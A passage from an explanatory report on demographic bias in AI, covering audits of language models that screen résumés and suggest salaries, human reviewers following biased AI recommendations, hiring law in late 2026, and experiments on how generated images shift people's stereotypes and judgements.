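*Laissez-Faire Harms* (Shieh, Vassel and colleagues, 2025) reports that in stories about students, Claude made a character called Juan a struggling student 1,380 times and a star student once. Latino characters might appear often enough in such stories, but nearly all the successful ones are missing, and that omission makes the pattern a stereotype. Medical training materials can also combine stereotyping with omission. *Generation of Case-Based Materials Using Large Language Models in Health Professions Education* reports that AI-written practice cases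 have over-represented stereotyped groups, while a set about elderly patients included few who were Indigenous or LGBTQIA+. Trainees who learn from such cases could form fixed ideas about some groups of patients and learn nothing about others.

INCLUDE-BENCH suggests how the cycle could continue as new models are trained. The researchers used CLIP to score how well each picture fitted a description of a disabled person, and the clusters full of wheelchairs and blindfolds scored highest. A developer who used such scores to choose training pictures would keep those showing wheelchairs and discard those showing disabled people at desks, so the next model would be trained on even less variety. But Dev and colleagues offer the cycle as a way of thinking about harms and don't test it. None of these studies followed a model through several rounds of training to see whether omissions led to stronger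 stereotypes.

Dev and colleagues argue that a measure of erasure should be based on whether a group is covered at all, whatever its share of the population. Female surgeons are a minority in the United States, but they exist, so a model should sometimes show one. A model that matches the census for every large group could still fail this standard by leaving out small ones. The standard doesn't specify how often a group should appear. To increase coverage, developers have to change what the model draws when the prompt doesn't specify a group, and some of the best-known attempts at correction went wrong this way.

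## AI in hiring: who is favoured and why results conflict

A language model that scores job applications can directly keep a woman from getting a job, whereas a picture of an all-male engineering team can do so only if somebody sees it and acts on it. In the invented example of the dialysis firm, the model gave Daniel 82 points and Danielle 76. Most tests of recent chatbots have instead found a small preference for women, although several of the models also suggest lower pay for them. The results on race are harder to reconcile.

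### From the advert to the offer

Stereotypes can affect hiring before anyone applies. In 2011 Gaucher, Friesen and Kay reported that job adverts full of words such as "competitive" and "dominant" made women less likely to feel they would belong in the job. A firm that uses a chatbot to write its adverts may get this wording without asking for it.

Once applications arrive, software may search them for the best matches. One method is to use an embedding model, which turns each text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software compares each résumé's list with the job description's and passes on the closest matches. A recruiter may never open the rest. A chatbot might then score the selected résumés, or answer yes or no on whether to interview each applicant, and later suggest a salary. A person usually makes the final decision with the model's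 recommendation on the screen.

A study of one hiring step can't show who gets the job. A woman could appear less often in candidate searches, score higher when she does appear, and still receive a lower salary offer.

### A paired test with 1,000 résumés

Suppose the dialysis firm submits each of 1,000 engineering résumés to the model twice, once under a man's name and once under a woman's. Each time, the model outputs yes or no on whether to interview the candidate.

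| | Woman's name: yes | Woman's name: no |
|---|---|---|
| Man's name: yes | 500 | 30 |
| Man's name: no | 50 | 420 |

The men get 530 interviews and the women 550, a gap of 2 percentage points in the women's favour. Only the 80 pairs with different answers reveal anything about the gap. If the model had no overall preference, they would split roughly 40 to 40. McNemar's test, the usual check for this kind of data, measures how far the split departs from that:

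(|30 − 50| − 1)² / (30 + 50) = 361 / 80 = 4.5

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 less than one time in twenty, so the firm has fair evidence of a preference for women.

The average does not show how often the name changed the answer, which the table puts at 80 of the 1,000 résumés. If those 80 pairs had split 40 to 40, the firm would have reported no gap, yet 80 applicants would still have won or lost an interview because of a name.

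Researchers use many names for each group, because a difference between one pair, such as Daniel and Danielle, might come from those particular names rather than from gender. They also often set the model's temperature to zero so that random variation in its answers isn't mistaken for an effect of the name.

### Who got the higher scores

Research on AI hiring is usually compared with studies of human recruiters. Bertrand and Mullainathan sent invented résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago and reported in 2004 that résumés with typically white names got 50% more callbacks than those with typically Black names. In a similar 2022 study, Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 applications to large American companies and found that distinctively Black names lowered the contact rate by 2.1 percentage points.

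Wilson and Caliskan (2024) found a similar preference for white names in an early audit of language models, *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*. They tested three embedding models on 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions in nine occupations. For each model and occupation, they took the 10% of résumés closest to each job description and checked whether one group appeared there more often than expected by chance. White names had a significant advantage in 85.1% of these tests and Black names in 8.6%. Men's names had a significant advantage in 51.9% and women's names in 11.1%.

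The 85.1% is a share of tests, not the share of places won by white applicants. Women's names did better in only a few occupations, but one of them was engineering, where about 15% of American workers are women, so the models weren't simply matching names to the people who usually do a job. Wilson and Caliskan suggest that the models treat white and male as the default for every job.

*JobFair* (Wang and Wu, 2024) found that seven of ten language models were biased against men in at least one industry, most strongly in healthcare. In VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), An, Huang, Lin and Tai describe how they had five chatbots score about 361,000 invented résumés from 0 to 100. All five scored women higher than men, and most scored Black men lower than white men. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave Black women 0.38 points more than white men, white women 0.22 more and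 Black men 0.30 less.

Such small differences on a 100-point scale can still affect who gets an interview, because many applicants score close to any cut-off. If an employer interviewed everyone with at least 80 points, about 35% of applicants would qualify. The bias in GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores would raise a Black woman's chance of an interview by 1.7 percentage points and lower a Black man's by 1.4.

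*Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2025) also found that models slightly favoured women, but in its tests non-white candidates did better too.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, June 2026), the broadest comparison of models, gave 14 models the same task, based on 6,007 real American adverts for entry-level jobs. Each model received an advert and a candidate's profile and answered yes or no to offering a phone interview. The study compared 24,024 pairs of profiles per model for race and 48,048 for gender. The table shows the gaps between groups in percentage points, names the favoured group and lists older models first. Brackets mark gaps that chance could explain.

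| Model | Race gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | White, 2.12 | Men, 1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | (Black, 0.35) | Women, 5.80 |
| GPT-4o mini | Black, 0.61 | Women, 1.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Black, 3.01 | Women, 0.84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | (Black, 0.16) | Women, 0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Black, 0.37 | (Women, 0.03) |
| GPT-oss-120b | (Black, 0.16) | Women, 0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Black, 1.04 | Women, 2.12 |
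| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Black, 0.70 | Women, 0.41 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Black, 0.40 | No result |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Black, 1.04 | Women, 0.63 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | (Black, 0.14) | (Men, 0.11) |
| Gemma 4 31B | Black, 0.67 | Women, 0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | Black, 1.60 | Women, 0.67 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, was the only model that clearly favoured white or male candidates. Three of the smallest gaps (Gemini's and Grok's on race, and Gemma's on gender) would no longer be statistically significant after a correction for the number of models tested.

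GPT-5.4 mini looks the fairest, with no clear gap on either count. But it gave the Black and the white candidate different answers in 1,775 pairs, about 7% of the total, favouring each almost equally often. Some of these differences may be random variation between runs, since a temperature of zero doesn't guarantee identical answers. In the rest, the candidate's name would have affected the answer, but in opposite directions that cancel out in the average.

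The preference for women also appears outside the West. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) converted 60 American résumés into the standard Japanese format and had five models score them in Japanese from 1 to 10. Résumés with women's names scored 0.16 points higher on average, and the gap was significant for every model except Llama 3.3 70B. They also scored higher on fit with Japanese workplace culture, although women hold only about 11% of managerial posts in Japan. The advantage was about as large for finance managers and doctors as for secretaries and nurses, so stereotypes about which sex suits which job can't be the main cause.

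Telling the models to ignore name and gender did not reliably reduce the gap. When Hoffstedde and colleagues deleted the names, the gap almost disappeared, but this was inevitable because the two versions were then identical. Real résumés contain other clues to gender. Wilson and Caliskan cite research in which women more often used words like "cared" and "volunteered", while men more often used "repaired" and "competed".

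### Higher marks but lower pay

A model that favours women in hiring may still offer them less money. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, April 2026) used 120 real résumés to test seven models, asking separately how qualified each candidate was, whether to hire them, and what to pay. The models were 14.46% more likely to hire women than men with identical résumés, and nearly every model also rated the women as better qualified. But all the models except GPT-4 and Gemini offered women less on average.

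Mistral had the biggest pay gap. For consulting jobs, under one version of the prompt, it offered women 89 cents for every dollar it offered men. Across all industries, the gap was under 3 cents. The study grew out of a 2024 master's thesis, and its models, which include Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, are now old.

In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) have since found a similar pay gap and traced part of its cause. They made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés for each of six racial and ethnic groups, with the same work history, education and skills. Five models then suggested salaries, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert trained in fairness. In all ten combinations of model and role, the suggested salaries were higher for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%. For comparison, an EU directive requires employers to examine a gender pay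 gap jointly with workers' representatives only if it reaches 5% and has no objective justification.

But the two versions also differed in wording. The men's résumés described the candidate with words such as "decisive" and "technical lead", while the women's used words such as "empathetic" and "people manager". To separate the effect of the wording from that of the name and pronouns, Keita and colleagues also made versions of 300 of the résumés with the man's name and pronouns and the women's wording, and vice versa.

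Four models suggested salaries for these versions. The men's wording raised the suggested salary for every model in both roles, by 1.0% to 2.9%. A man's name and pronouns raised it by 1.2% to 1.5% for three of the four models in the ordinary role, but for only one in the expert role. The name had no clear effect on GPT-4o mini's suggestions in either role. Deleting names would therefore leave much of the gap in place, at least if real applicants describe themselves in similarly gendered terms.

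One possible reason that models give women higher marks but lower pay is that they learn from real salaries on the web, which are lower for women on average. Post-training may discourage a model from rejecting women without addressing the pay it offers them, much as it improved answers about race more than judgements based on dialect. Neither study tested this explanation.

### The same candidate under a different advert

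Most audits change the candidate but keep the job advert fixed. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), of the Japanese recruitment company Recruit, changed both in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*. They tested six small models that anyone can download. Each model rated from 1 to 10 how strongly it would recommend a job to a candidate, as a job-matching website might.

Women scored 6.72 on average when job adverts stressed competition and dominance, and 7.53 when the adverts stressed cooperation and support. Men's scores differed less, at 6.85 and 7.11. Most of the difference in women's scores remained when the models were given only the job description, without its title.

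Women scored 0.42 points higher than men when the job adverts used cooperative wording, but women and men scored nearly the same under competitive wording (6.72 and 6.85). Kitahara and Yamaguchi call this a penalty for women under competitive wording, but it looks more like a bonus for women in jobs that fit a stereotype about them.

The results for race have the same problem. One set of adverts promised equal opportunity, while the other asked for qualities like "seamless cultural fit", which can be code for resembling current employees.

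| Candidate's stated race or ethnicity | Inclusive advert | "Cultural fit" advert |
|---|---|---|
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 |
| Black | 8.45 | 6.25 |
| Asian | 8.26 | 6.69 |
| Hispanic | 8.38 | 6.41 |

Black candidates lost the most, 2.2 points, when the wording changed from inclusive to "cultural fit". The change removed most of an advantage that the inclusive wording had created, but white candidates had the lowest average in both columns.

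The models also played job-seekers and rated their interest in each job. When the advert asked for cultural fit, the ratings fell by 1.60 points in the role of a Black applicant and by 0.68 in the role of a white applicant. These ratings are weak evidence of how real applicants would react, but they could help a firm choose which adverts to test on people.

The study states each candidate's sex and race outright, while most of the others only hint at them with a name. The wording of an advert could therefore matter less when a model has to infer the candidate's sex and race.

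### Why the audits disagree

Most of the main studies of chatbots since 2024 find that women get slightly better marks or more interviews than men, even though the studies used different résumés and prompts. The conflicting results on gender come mainly from studies of embedding models, older chatbots and pay. On race, even studies of similar models disagree.

The choice of names accounts for part of this, and Wilson and Caliskan tested its effect. In their main experiment, the white names appeared about 5.5 times as often as the Black names in a large collection of web text, to match the proportions of white and Black people in the United States. When they used white names that were no more common than the Black ones, the result reversed, with Black names favoured in 51.9% of tests and white names in 22.2%. The embedding models seem to have responded to how common a name was as well as to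 the race it suggested.

This does not make the original 85.1% an error, because real Black applicants tend to have rarer names, and a system that marks down rare names will harm them whatever the reason. The first set of names is better for estimating who would lose out in practice, and the second is better for testing whether race itself is the cause.

Names can also fail to convey the intended group. Keita and colleagues asked four of the models they tested to identify the race or ethnicity in some of the résumés, which also mentioned clubs and languages. The models nearly always identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic résumés correctly, but did so for only 48% of the Native American résumés and 8% of the white ones. Most of the failures were responses that the group couldn't be determined. A gap between "white" and "Black" names may therefore partly reflect the difference between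 a résumé that suggests no particular race and one that does.

Some conflicts arise because researchers report race and gender separately. Take GPT-3.5 Turbo's marks in the study by An and colleagues, with white men as zero:

- Black candidates: (0.38 − 0.30) / 2 = 0.04
- White candidates: (0.22 + 0) / 2 = 0.11

An audit that looked only at race would find a gap of 0.07 points and might report hardly any bias, because the advantage for Black women would offset most of the penalty for Black men. In Wilson and Caliskan's tests, too, white men were favoured over Black men every time, while white women were favoured over Black women in only 48.1% of tests. These results show that the combination of race and gender matters, but not why Black men fare worst. The combination also can't explain every conflict between studies, because Gao and colleagues found preferences for Black candidates overall.

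Results also depend on the task. When Gerszberg and colleagues tested the same models on the same résumés, the preference for women reversed when the question changed from hiring to pay. Realistic detail in the prompts may also affect results. Keita and colleagues cite Karvonen and Marks (2025), who found that simple instructions against bias stopped working once the prompts contained realistic context. Interview rates then favoured Black and female candidates by up to 12 percentage points, a much larger gap than any in the June 2026 audit.

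The difference between embedding models and chatbots remains untested. The two kinds of model do different jobs and go through different final training. A good test would build an embedding model and a chatbot from the same base model and give both the same résumés.

Gao and colleagues think results conflict mainly because model generations differ. They suggest that post-training first pushed models past equality to favouring women and Black candidates, then later brought some of them closer to neutral. OpenAI's models fit this account. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured white candidates by 2.12 points, GPT-4o mini favoured Black candidates by 0.61 points, and GPT-5.4 mini had no clear preference. Every model had the same prompt and profiles, so the task can't explain these differences.

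The evidence for a turning point in 2024 is weaker, since it depends on a single model from 2023. That model favoured men in the audit by Gao and colleagues but women in the one by An and colleagues. This might be because OpenAI released several versions under the same name. But *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two earlier résumé audits that tested the same version, and one found extensive gender and racial bias while the other found none. The design of those audits must have affected their results.

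None of these studies shows that post-training caused the shift. Gaebler and colleagues offer it as a hypothesis. Testing it would require scores from the same model before and after post-training, which outsiders can rarely get for commercial models.

An audit's procedure can also create apparent bias. When a model compares two résumés side by side, it may prefer whichever comes first, so if an audit always put the man first, the model would seem to prefer men. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) cites an audit in which order effects and ties were about as large as the demographic differences being measured. Testing each pair in both orders removes this problem.

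Even a reliable gap between two groups doesn't show which group the model treats unusually. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) therefore included résumés without names. Some models gave named candidates lower marks than nameless ones, whatever their race or sex, and others gave them higher marks. A model that marks down named men and women equally could still pass an ordinary paired test, which compares only the two groups.

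Most audits also test only American racial categories and two genders, so a model that passes them could still be unfair in ways that few people have checked. *Can AI Judge You?* reports mixed evidence from India, where one study found that models shortlisted dominant-caste names more often, while another found that changing names in interview transcripts had no significant effect. *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (2025) found less gender and racial bias in recent models, but still considerable bias by educational background. Age may matter too, as ChatGPT rated older men higher than older women.

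### When a person makes the final choice

Employers often respond to worries about biased software by keeping a person in charge. In a 2024 survey, only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. Human review protects applicants only if the reviewer is willing to disagree with the software. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people are willing to do so.

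The study recruited 575 people in the United States online, 528 of whom provided usable data. For each vacancy, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Two qualified candidates were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the version. The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified and was included to check attention. All the candidates compared were men. Anyone who left out the unqualified candidate therefore had to pick two from one group and one from the other.

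Participants first chose without help and then saw recommendations from what they believed was an AI system. The researchers made these recommendations balanced, moderately biased or completely one-sided. The moderate bias either followed the preferences of real embedding models or reversed them. The table gives the estimated chance that a participant chose two white candidates and one of another race.

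| AI recommendation | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Only white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Mostly white candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Balanced | 49% | 54% |
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Mostly non-white candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Only non-white candidates | 9% | 14% |

People showed no clear racial preference of their own, but they followed the racial bias in the software's recommendations. The much-quoted figure of 90% applies when the software recommended only candidates from one group, which is a more extreme bias than the researchers measured in the models. When the bias was moderate, people chose candidates from each group in close to the proportions the software recommended, with no significant difference.

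The experiment's design probably encouraged participants to follow the AI. The qualified candidates were about equally good, so participants had little else to base a choice on and lost nothing by following it. Real recruiters have more at stake and may know the job better, though they often have little time as well. The findings therefore apply best to decisions between similar candidates, where a small bias could most easily change the result.

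Doubting the AI only partly protected people from its influence. For high-status jobs, people who thought the recommendations were poor were still 45 percentage points less likely to choose mostly white candidates when the AI recommended only non-white ones. People who called the recommendations unimportant hardly changed their choices when one-sided recommendations matched common stereotypes about race and status (4 points on average), but shifted by 49 points when the recommendations contradicted those stereotypes. Hiring experience made no clear difference.

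In half of the study design, participants also took an implicit association test before choosing candidates. This test measures how quickly people sort words and pictures into pairs of categories, such as a race and a level of status. University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that bias dropped by 13% when people took the test first, and suggests that companies could use such tests in training.

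The paper supports a weaker claim, that people who took the test first tended to choose more candidates who went against the stereotype for the job, such as Black men for high-status posts. The overall pattern was significant, but none of the individual comparisons was. This pattern in their choices doesn't show that they followed a biased AI any less. Their test scores did not predict their choices, so the test may simply have reminded them to think about race. Nobody measured whether the effect lasted until the next day.

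Aylin Caliskan, one of the researchers, said in the university's report that she did not "want to place all the responsibility on people using AI". The results support her view. A reviewer who sees one shortlist at a time can't easily tell that the software favoured the same group in the previous hundred.

### The law in December 2026

American law forbids employers to base hiring decisions on race, sex, religion, national origin, disability or, for people aged 40 and over, age. It protects majority groups too, and in *Ames v. Ohio* (2025) the Supreme Court held that their members don't have to meet a higher standard of proof than anyone else. An employer whose software favours women is therefore also at legal risk.

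A method can also be unlawful if it treats everyone alike on paper but screens out one group much more often without good reason. Regulators have long used the four-fifths rule as a rough check for this. It compares two groups' selection rates:

ratio = lower selection rate / higher selection rate

If a firm selects 60% of male applicants and 45% of female applicants, the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75. Because this is below 0.8, it counts as initial evidence of what lawyers call adverse impact, and the employer may have to show that the selection method is relevant to the job. The ratio alone can't prove discrimination or rule it out.

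The rule can change how serious an audit result looks. In the June 2026 audit, GPT-3.5 Turbo accepted 91% of candidates, so its gap of about 2 points gives a ratio of roughly 0.98. Claude 3 Haiku accepted only 25%. Its 5.8-point gap means it accepted roughly 22% of men and 28% of women, a ratio of about 0.79, which would narrowly fail the rule.

The rule can also miss bias against people of a particular race and sex. Suppose a firm has equal numbers of applicants from four groups and selects 50% of white men, 50% of white women, 58% of Black women and 38% of Black men. The ratio is 0.96 for race and 0.81 for sex, so both pass. But Black men are selected at only 0.66 times the rate of Black women.

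In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal effects. The order did not repeal the law, so applicants can still sue.

In the leading case, *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, sued the software company in 2023 after more than 100 rejections from employers that used its system. Workday doesn't employ the people it screens for its customers, but in 2024 the court accepted that it could be liable as the employers' agent. In 2025 the court let applicants over 40 join the age claim as a group. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge ruled that Workday must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers. The ruling did not decide whether the software had discriminated.

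Since July 2023, New York City has gone further than federal law by requiring independent bias audits of automated hiring tools. The audits must report selection ratios for race and sex separately and for combinations of the two, which would expose the problem in the four-group example. However, the city sets no minimum ratio that a tool must meet.

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, classes AI systems for recruiting and selecting people as high-risk. Makers of these systems must manage risks, check data quality, document how the systems work and make human oversight possible. The Act also requires that the people overseeing a system be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, a problem that Wilson and colleagues measured. An on-screen warning might meet that requirement without changing many decisions.

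These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for hiring systems. The postponement cannot take effect until the European Parliament and the member states adopt it, so employers need to confirm that it is in force before relying on the later date.

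## How biased images change judgements of other people

The pictures on the dialysis firm's recruitment page could affect how a manager judges the next applicant, even though they contain no advice about any applicant, unlike the recommendations in the hiring experiment by Wilson and colleagues.

This could happen in two ways. After seeing many pictures of male engineers, the manager may come to associate the job with men, so that a male applicant seems to fit it better. The pictures could also raise the manager's standard for judging people. Generated faces tend to be good-looking, and a real applicant may seem less impressive after the manager has seen many of them. This higher standard could count against every real applicant, including those who benefit from the association because they resemble the people in the pictures.

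### Learning a bias from a model

Glickman and Sharot (2024) ran the most detailed tests of learned associations in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. They began with a task that has a right answer, unlike many questions about stereotypes. Fifty people saw sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were sad, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition model trained on their 5,000 answers classified 65% of new sets as sad.

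The researchers retrained the model on other answers to find out why it exaggerated. In the table, bias is how many percentage points the share of "sad" answers is above 50%.

| Answers the model learned from | Share that were correct | Bias in the answers | Bias in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| True answers with a small bias added | 97% | 3 | 3 |
| People's answers | 63% | 3 | 15 |
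| Random answers with a small bias added | 50% | 3 | 50 |

The model in the last row labelled every face "sad". It could learn nothing about faces from random answers, so, like the program that labelled blurred photographs, it was right most often when it always gave the more common answer. A model trained on accurate answers could rely on the faces instead. Whether the same 3-point bias grew therefore depended on how noisy the answers were. People also disagree a good deal about whether someone looks competent or professional, so a model trained on such ratings may be especially likely to exaggerate any bias in them.

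Glickman and Sharot then tested whether the model's bias would spread back to people. Fifty new participants first did the task alone and said "sad" 50% of the time. Then, for each of 300 sets, they gave an answer, saw the model's answer and could change their own. The researchers counted only the first answer for each set. On average, 56% of these were "sad", rising from 51% in the first block of 50 sets to 61% in the last. People had picked up the model's bias and were applying it before they saw its answer.

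Other groups did the same task with answers from people instead of the model, or with a false label on the source.

| Real source of the answers | What participants believed | Changed their answer after a disagreement | Bias they learned (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Model | 33% | 6.4 |
| Model | Person | 17% | 3.9 |
| People | Model | 32% | 2.5 |
| People | Person | 11% | 0.9 (could be chance) |

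Participants changed their answers about twice as often, or more, when they thought they were disagreeing with an AI. The bias they learned depended on both the label and the real source. But the human answers were biased by only about 5 points, compared with the model's 15, so participants had less bias to learn from them. The experiment didn't include a person who said "sad" 65% of the time, who might have passed on as much bias as the model.

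In a second experiment, 120 people watched moving dots for a second and estimated what percentage went to the right. They worked with three simple programs. One always gave the right answer, one gave answers about 25 points too high on average, and one made errors of about the same size in both directions. With the biased program, people's own estimates were 2.7 points too high on average, compared with 0.6 points when they worked alone. With the accurate program, their average error fell from 15.0 points to 13.5. The effects were larger in longer sessions with a single program, where the biased one added about 5 points of bias and the accurate one reduced the average error by about 3.6 points.

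So people can learn accuracy from a machine as well as bias. However, participants said the accurate program had influenced them more than the biased one, although the researchers measured equal influence from both.

### The financial manager test

Dots and sad faces have little to do with stereotypes, so Glickman and Sharot also tested pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1. They requested 100 headshots of a financial manager, and observers classified 85 of them as white men. In the United States, men of all races hold only 44% of these jobs.

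In each of 100 rounds, a hundred participants looked at photographs of six real people and chose the one they thought most likely to be a financial manager. Half of the participants then saw 100 screens, each showing three AI-generated images of financial managers for 1.5 seconds. The control group saw abstract fractal patterns instead. Everyone then repeated the first task.

| Person chosen | Before managers | After managers | Before fractals | After fractals |
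|---|---|---|---|---|
| White man | 32.4% | 38.2% | 28.4% | 27.3% |
| White woman | 14.9% | 14.4% | 15.6% | 15.4% |
| Asian man | 14.7% | 14.6% | 12.0% | 11.2% |
| Asian woman | 20.2% | 17.1% | 20.5% | 19.7% |
| Black man | 6.6% | 5.6% | 8.8% | 9.3% |
| Black woman | 11.1% | 10.1% | 14.6% | 17.1% |

People who saw the managers chose white men 5.8 points more often than before, while the control group chose them 1.1 points less often. The 7-point difference is uncertain (95% confidence interval 1 to 13), but a follow-up experiment with a slightly different task also found the effect. Asian women, the second most popular choice at the start, accounted for more than half of the loss.

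If people had picked at random, they would have chosen white men about 17% of the time. People chose white men at nearly twice that rate before seeing any generated pictures, so most of the preference for white men did not come from the pictures.

It is also unclear how much the result reflects prejudice. Participants had just seen 300 headshots of "financial managers", so they may have treated those headshots as evidence when asked who was most likely to be one. Someone could change their guess about who works in the profession without thinking any less of the women in it. A hiring decision would be a stronger test. In a 2022 experiment by Vlasceanu and Amodio, people who saw stereotyped image-search results for a job favoured men more when hiring than people who saw less stereotyped results. This suggests that biased images can affect hiring decisions, although the pictures didn't come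 from an image generator.

### Experiments that found less, or something else

In a preregistered survey experiment reported in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki, 2024), seeing faces that left some groups out increased participants' racial and gender biases, while seeing more inclusive faces reduced them. The effect doesn't seem to be limited to AI. *Inclusive content reduces racial and gender biases* (2024) reports the result stated in its title from three preregistered experiments on popular media, with 1,800 participants in total.

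The most important null result comes from *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans’ Implicit Bias* (Sim, Brigham and colleagues, 2025). The researchers told participants that they were evaluating a prototype image generator. Participants chose prompts from a list that included 12 occupations, such as physicist and nurse, and saw four pictures for each. The pictures came from Stable Diffusion XL, but the researchers controlled how many showed women. Participants then took an implicit association test, on which zero means no association between men and brilliance and a higher score means a stronger one.

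| What participants saw | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects only | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| No pictures | | 0.18 | |
| All four workers of the stereotypical sex | 0.18 | | |
| Three of the four of the stereotypical sex | 0.15 | | |
| Two women and two men | 0.22 | | 0.17 |
| All four of the other sex | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Stereotyped pictures did not raise the score. With about 165 people in each group, the first study could have missed a small increase, but a large one is unlikely. Pictures that reversed the stereotype seemed to halve the score in the first study. In the second, the score of people who saw these pictures differed significantly from that of people who saw no pictures, but not from that of people who saw objects. In the third, the effect disappeared. On a simple average of the three studies, people who saw the reversed pictures scored about 0.04 lower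 than those who saw only objects, a difference that chance could explain.

Sim and colleagues suggest that people's existing association was already too strong for a few dozen pictures to increase it. They also note that the third study took place in February 2025, just after a presidential inauguration, when news about diversity policies may have tired people. This is possible, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and the first result may have been due to chance.

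Differences in what was measured may also explain why Sim and colleagues found less than the financial manager test did. Glickman and Sharot asked about the job shown in the pictures, as did Guilbeault and colleagues when their image-search experiment asked how old the people in a job were. Sim and colleagues instead measured a belief about intelligence, which none of the pictures showed. People may readily learn from pictures who does a job without changing their minds about who is clever. Asking the same participants both kinds of question would test this, but neither Glickman and Sharot nor Sim and colleagues did so.

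Text can have stronger effects than pictures, at least when it is given as advice. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025) had 782 people in four experiments look at photographs of strangers and choose words to describe their characters. Even without help, people chose more stereotypically masculine words for men and more feminine ones for women. When participants then received suggestions they believed came from an AI, stereotyped suggestions widened the gap between the sexes, and those that went against the stereotype reversed it. The same thing happened when GPT-3.5 turned the words into short character descriptions.

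Allan and colleagues found that people adopted stereotyped advice more readily than advice that reversed the stereotype. In their second experiment, people's choices showed 46% of the bias in the stereotyped suggestions but only 29% of the bias in the reversed ones. This comparison is partly unfair, because participants already leaned towards the stereotype, so matching the reversed suggestions required a larger change. Measured as a change from their starting point, the difference would narrow or even reverse. But participants were also less willing to accept feminine words than masculine words for men, while for women the kind of word the AI suggested made no difference.

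In Allan and colleagues' experiments, the advice was on the screen while people chose, so they could follow it without learning anything. Participants' first answers in Glickman and Sharot's study are better evidence of a lasting change, even if it lasted only until the end of the session. Allan and colleagues also used photographs of only young white adults, which kept race from affecting the results but makes it unclear whether other faces would give the same pattern.

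### Generated faces as a standard of comparison

Generated pictures can change the standard of comparison only if the people in them look different from real people. Alvero and colleagues audited 27 image generators and found a wider racial gap in predicted attractiveness than in photographs. They also asked whether generated faces are more attractive overall. Their prompts gave a group, a sex and an occupation, such as "Nigerian female lawyer", and never mentioned looks.

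In one study, 550 American adults rated 1,374 generated and photographed faces from 1 to 7. The photographs averaged 3.10. Faces from all 23 generators with enough rated pictures averaged higher, from 3.43 for Stable Diffusion 3 to 5.16 for OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. People also preferred the generated faces within each of six broad racial groups.

Software that predicts attractiveness gave a similar overall result, with generated faces scoring 1.23 standard deviations above photographs on the main scale. But the gap depended heavily on which photographs were used for comparison. It was 1.98 standard deviations against one collection of standardised portraits and only 0.06 against MEBeauty, a collection made for research on facial beauty. Professional fashion models scored higher on average than generated faces, although 37% of the generated women outscored the typical model.

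The software's ratings showed the gap between generated faces and photographs narrowing in newer versions of both Midjourney and OpenAI's generator. In human ratings, the gap narrowed only slightly for OpenAI, from 2.06 points above the photographs to 1.81, and widened for Midjourney, from 0.97 to 1.62. The human ratings are the better guide here because the question is how people see the faces. The software's main scale also fell just short of the agreement with human ratings that the researchers had required in advance (a correlation of 0.48, against a target of 0.50).

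That weakness matters for the racial ranking because the detailed comparison of 14 racial and national groups relies on software. White faces ranked first on one of three scales and Korean faces on another, but Ethiopian, Black and Nigerian faces took the bottom three places on all three, with Nigerian faces last. On the two scales designed to rate beauty, white faces also scored above Black and Nigerian faces in all 27 generators.

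Alvero and colleagues compared generated faces with photographs of people of the same race. Scores rose more for white faces than for Black faces when the faces were generated, by 0.73, 0.69 and 0.45 standard deviations on the three scales. A fixed bias in the software can't explain this difference, but a subtler bias could, such as a scale on which the same improvement raises scores more when the face is white.

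The researchers then adjusted for age, skin lightness, facial fat, blur and 38 other features, including hair and make-up. On the two main scales, 77% and 99% of the attractiveness gap between white and Black faces remained. On the third scale, the gap disappeared. However, the same software had produced both that score and the 38 features, so the adjustment may have removed attractiveness itself. The results suggest that generators depict white people as better-looking in ways these features don't capture. They don't show whether training data, post-training or something else is responsible.

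### What happened to the real candidates

Alvero and colleagues then tested whether attractive generated faces affect judgements of real people. In a preregistered hiring simulation, 570 American adults assessed applicants for a customer service job. Everyone assessed the same four candidates first, so the researchers could allow for how strict each person was.

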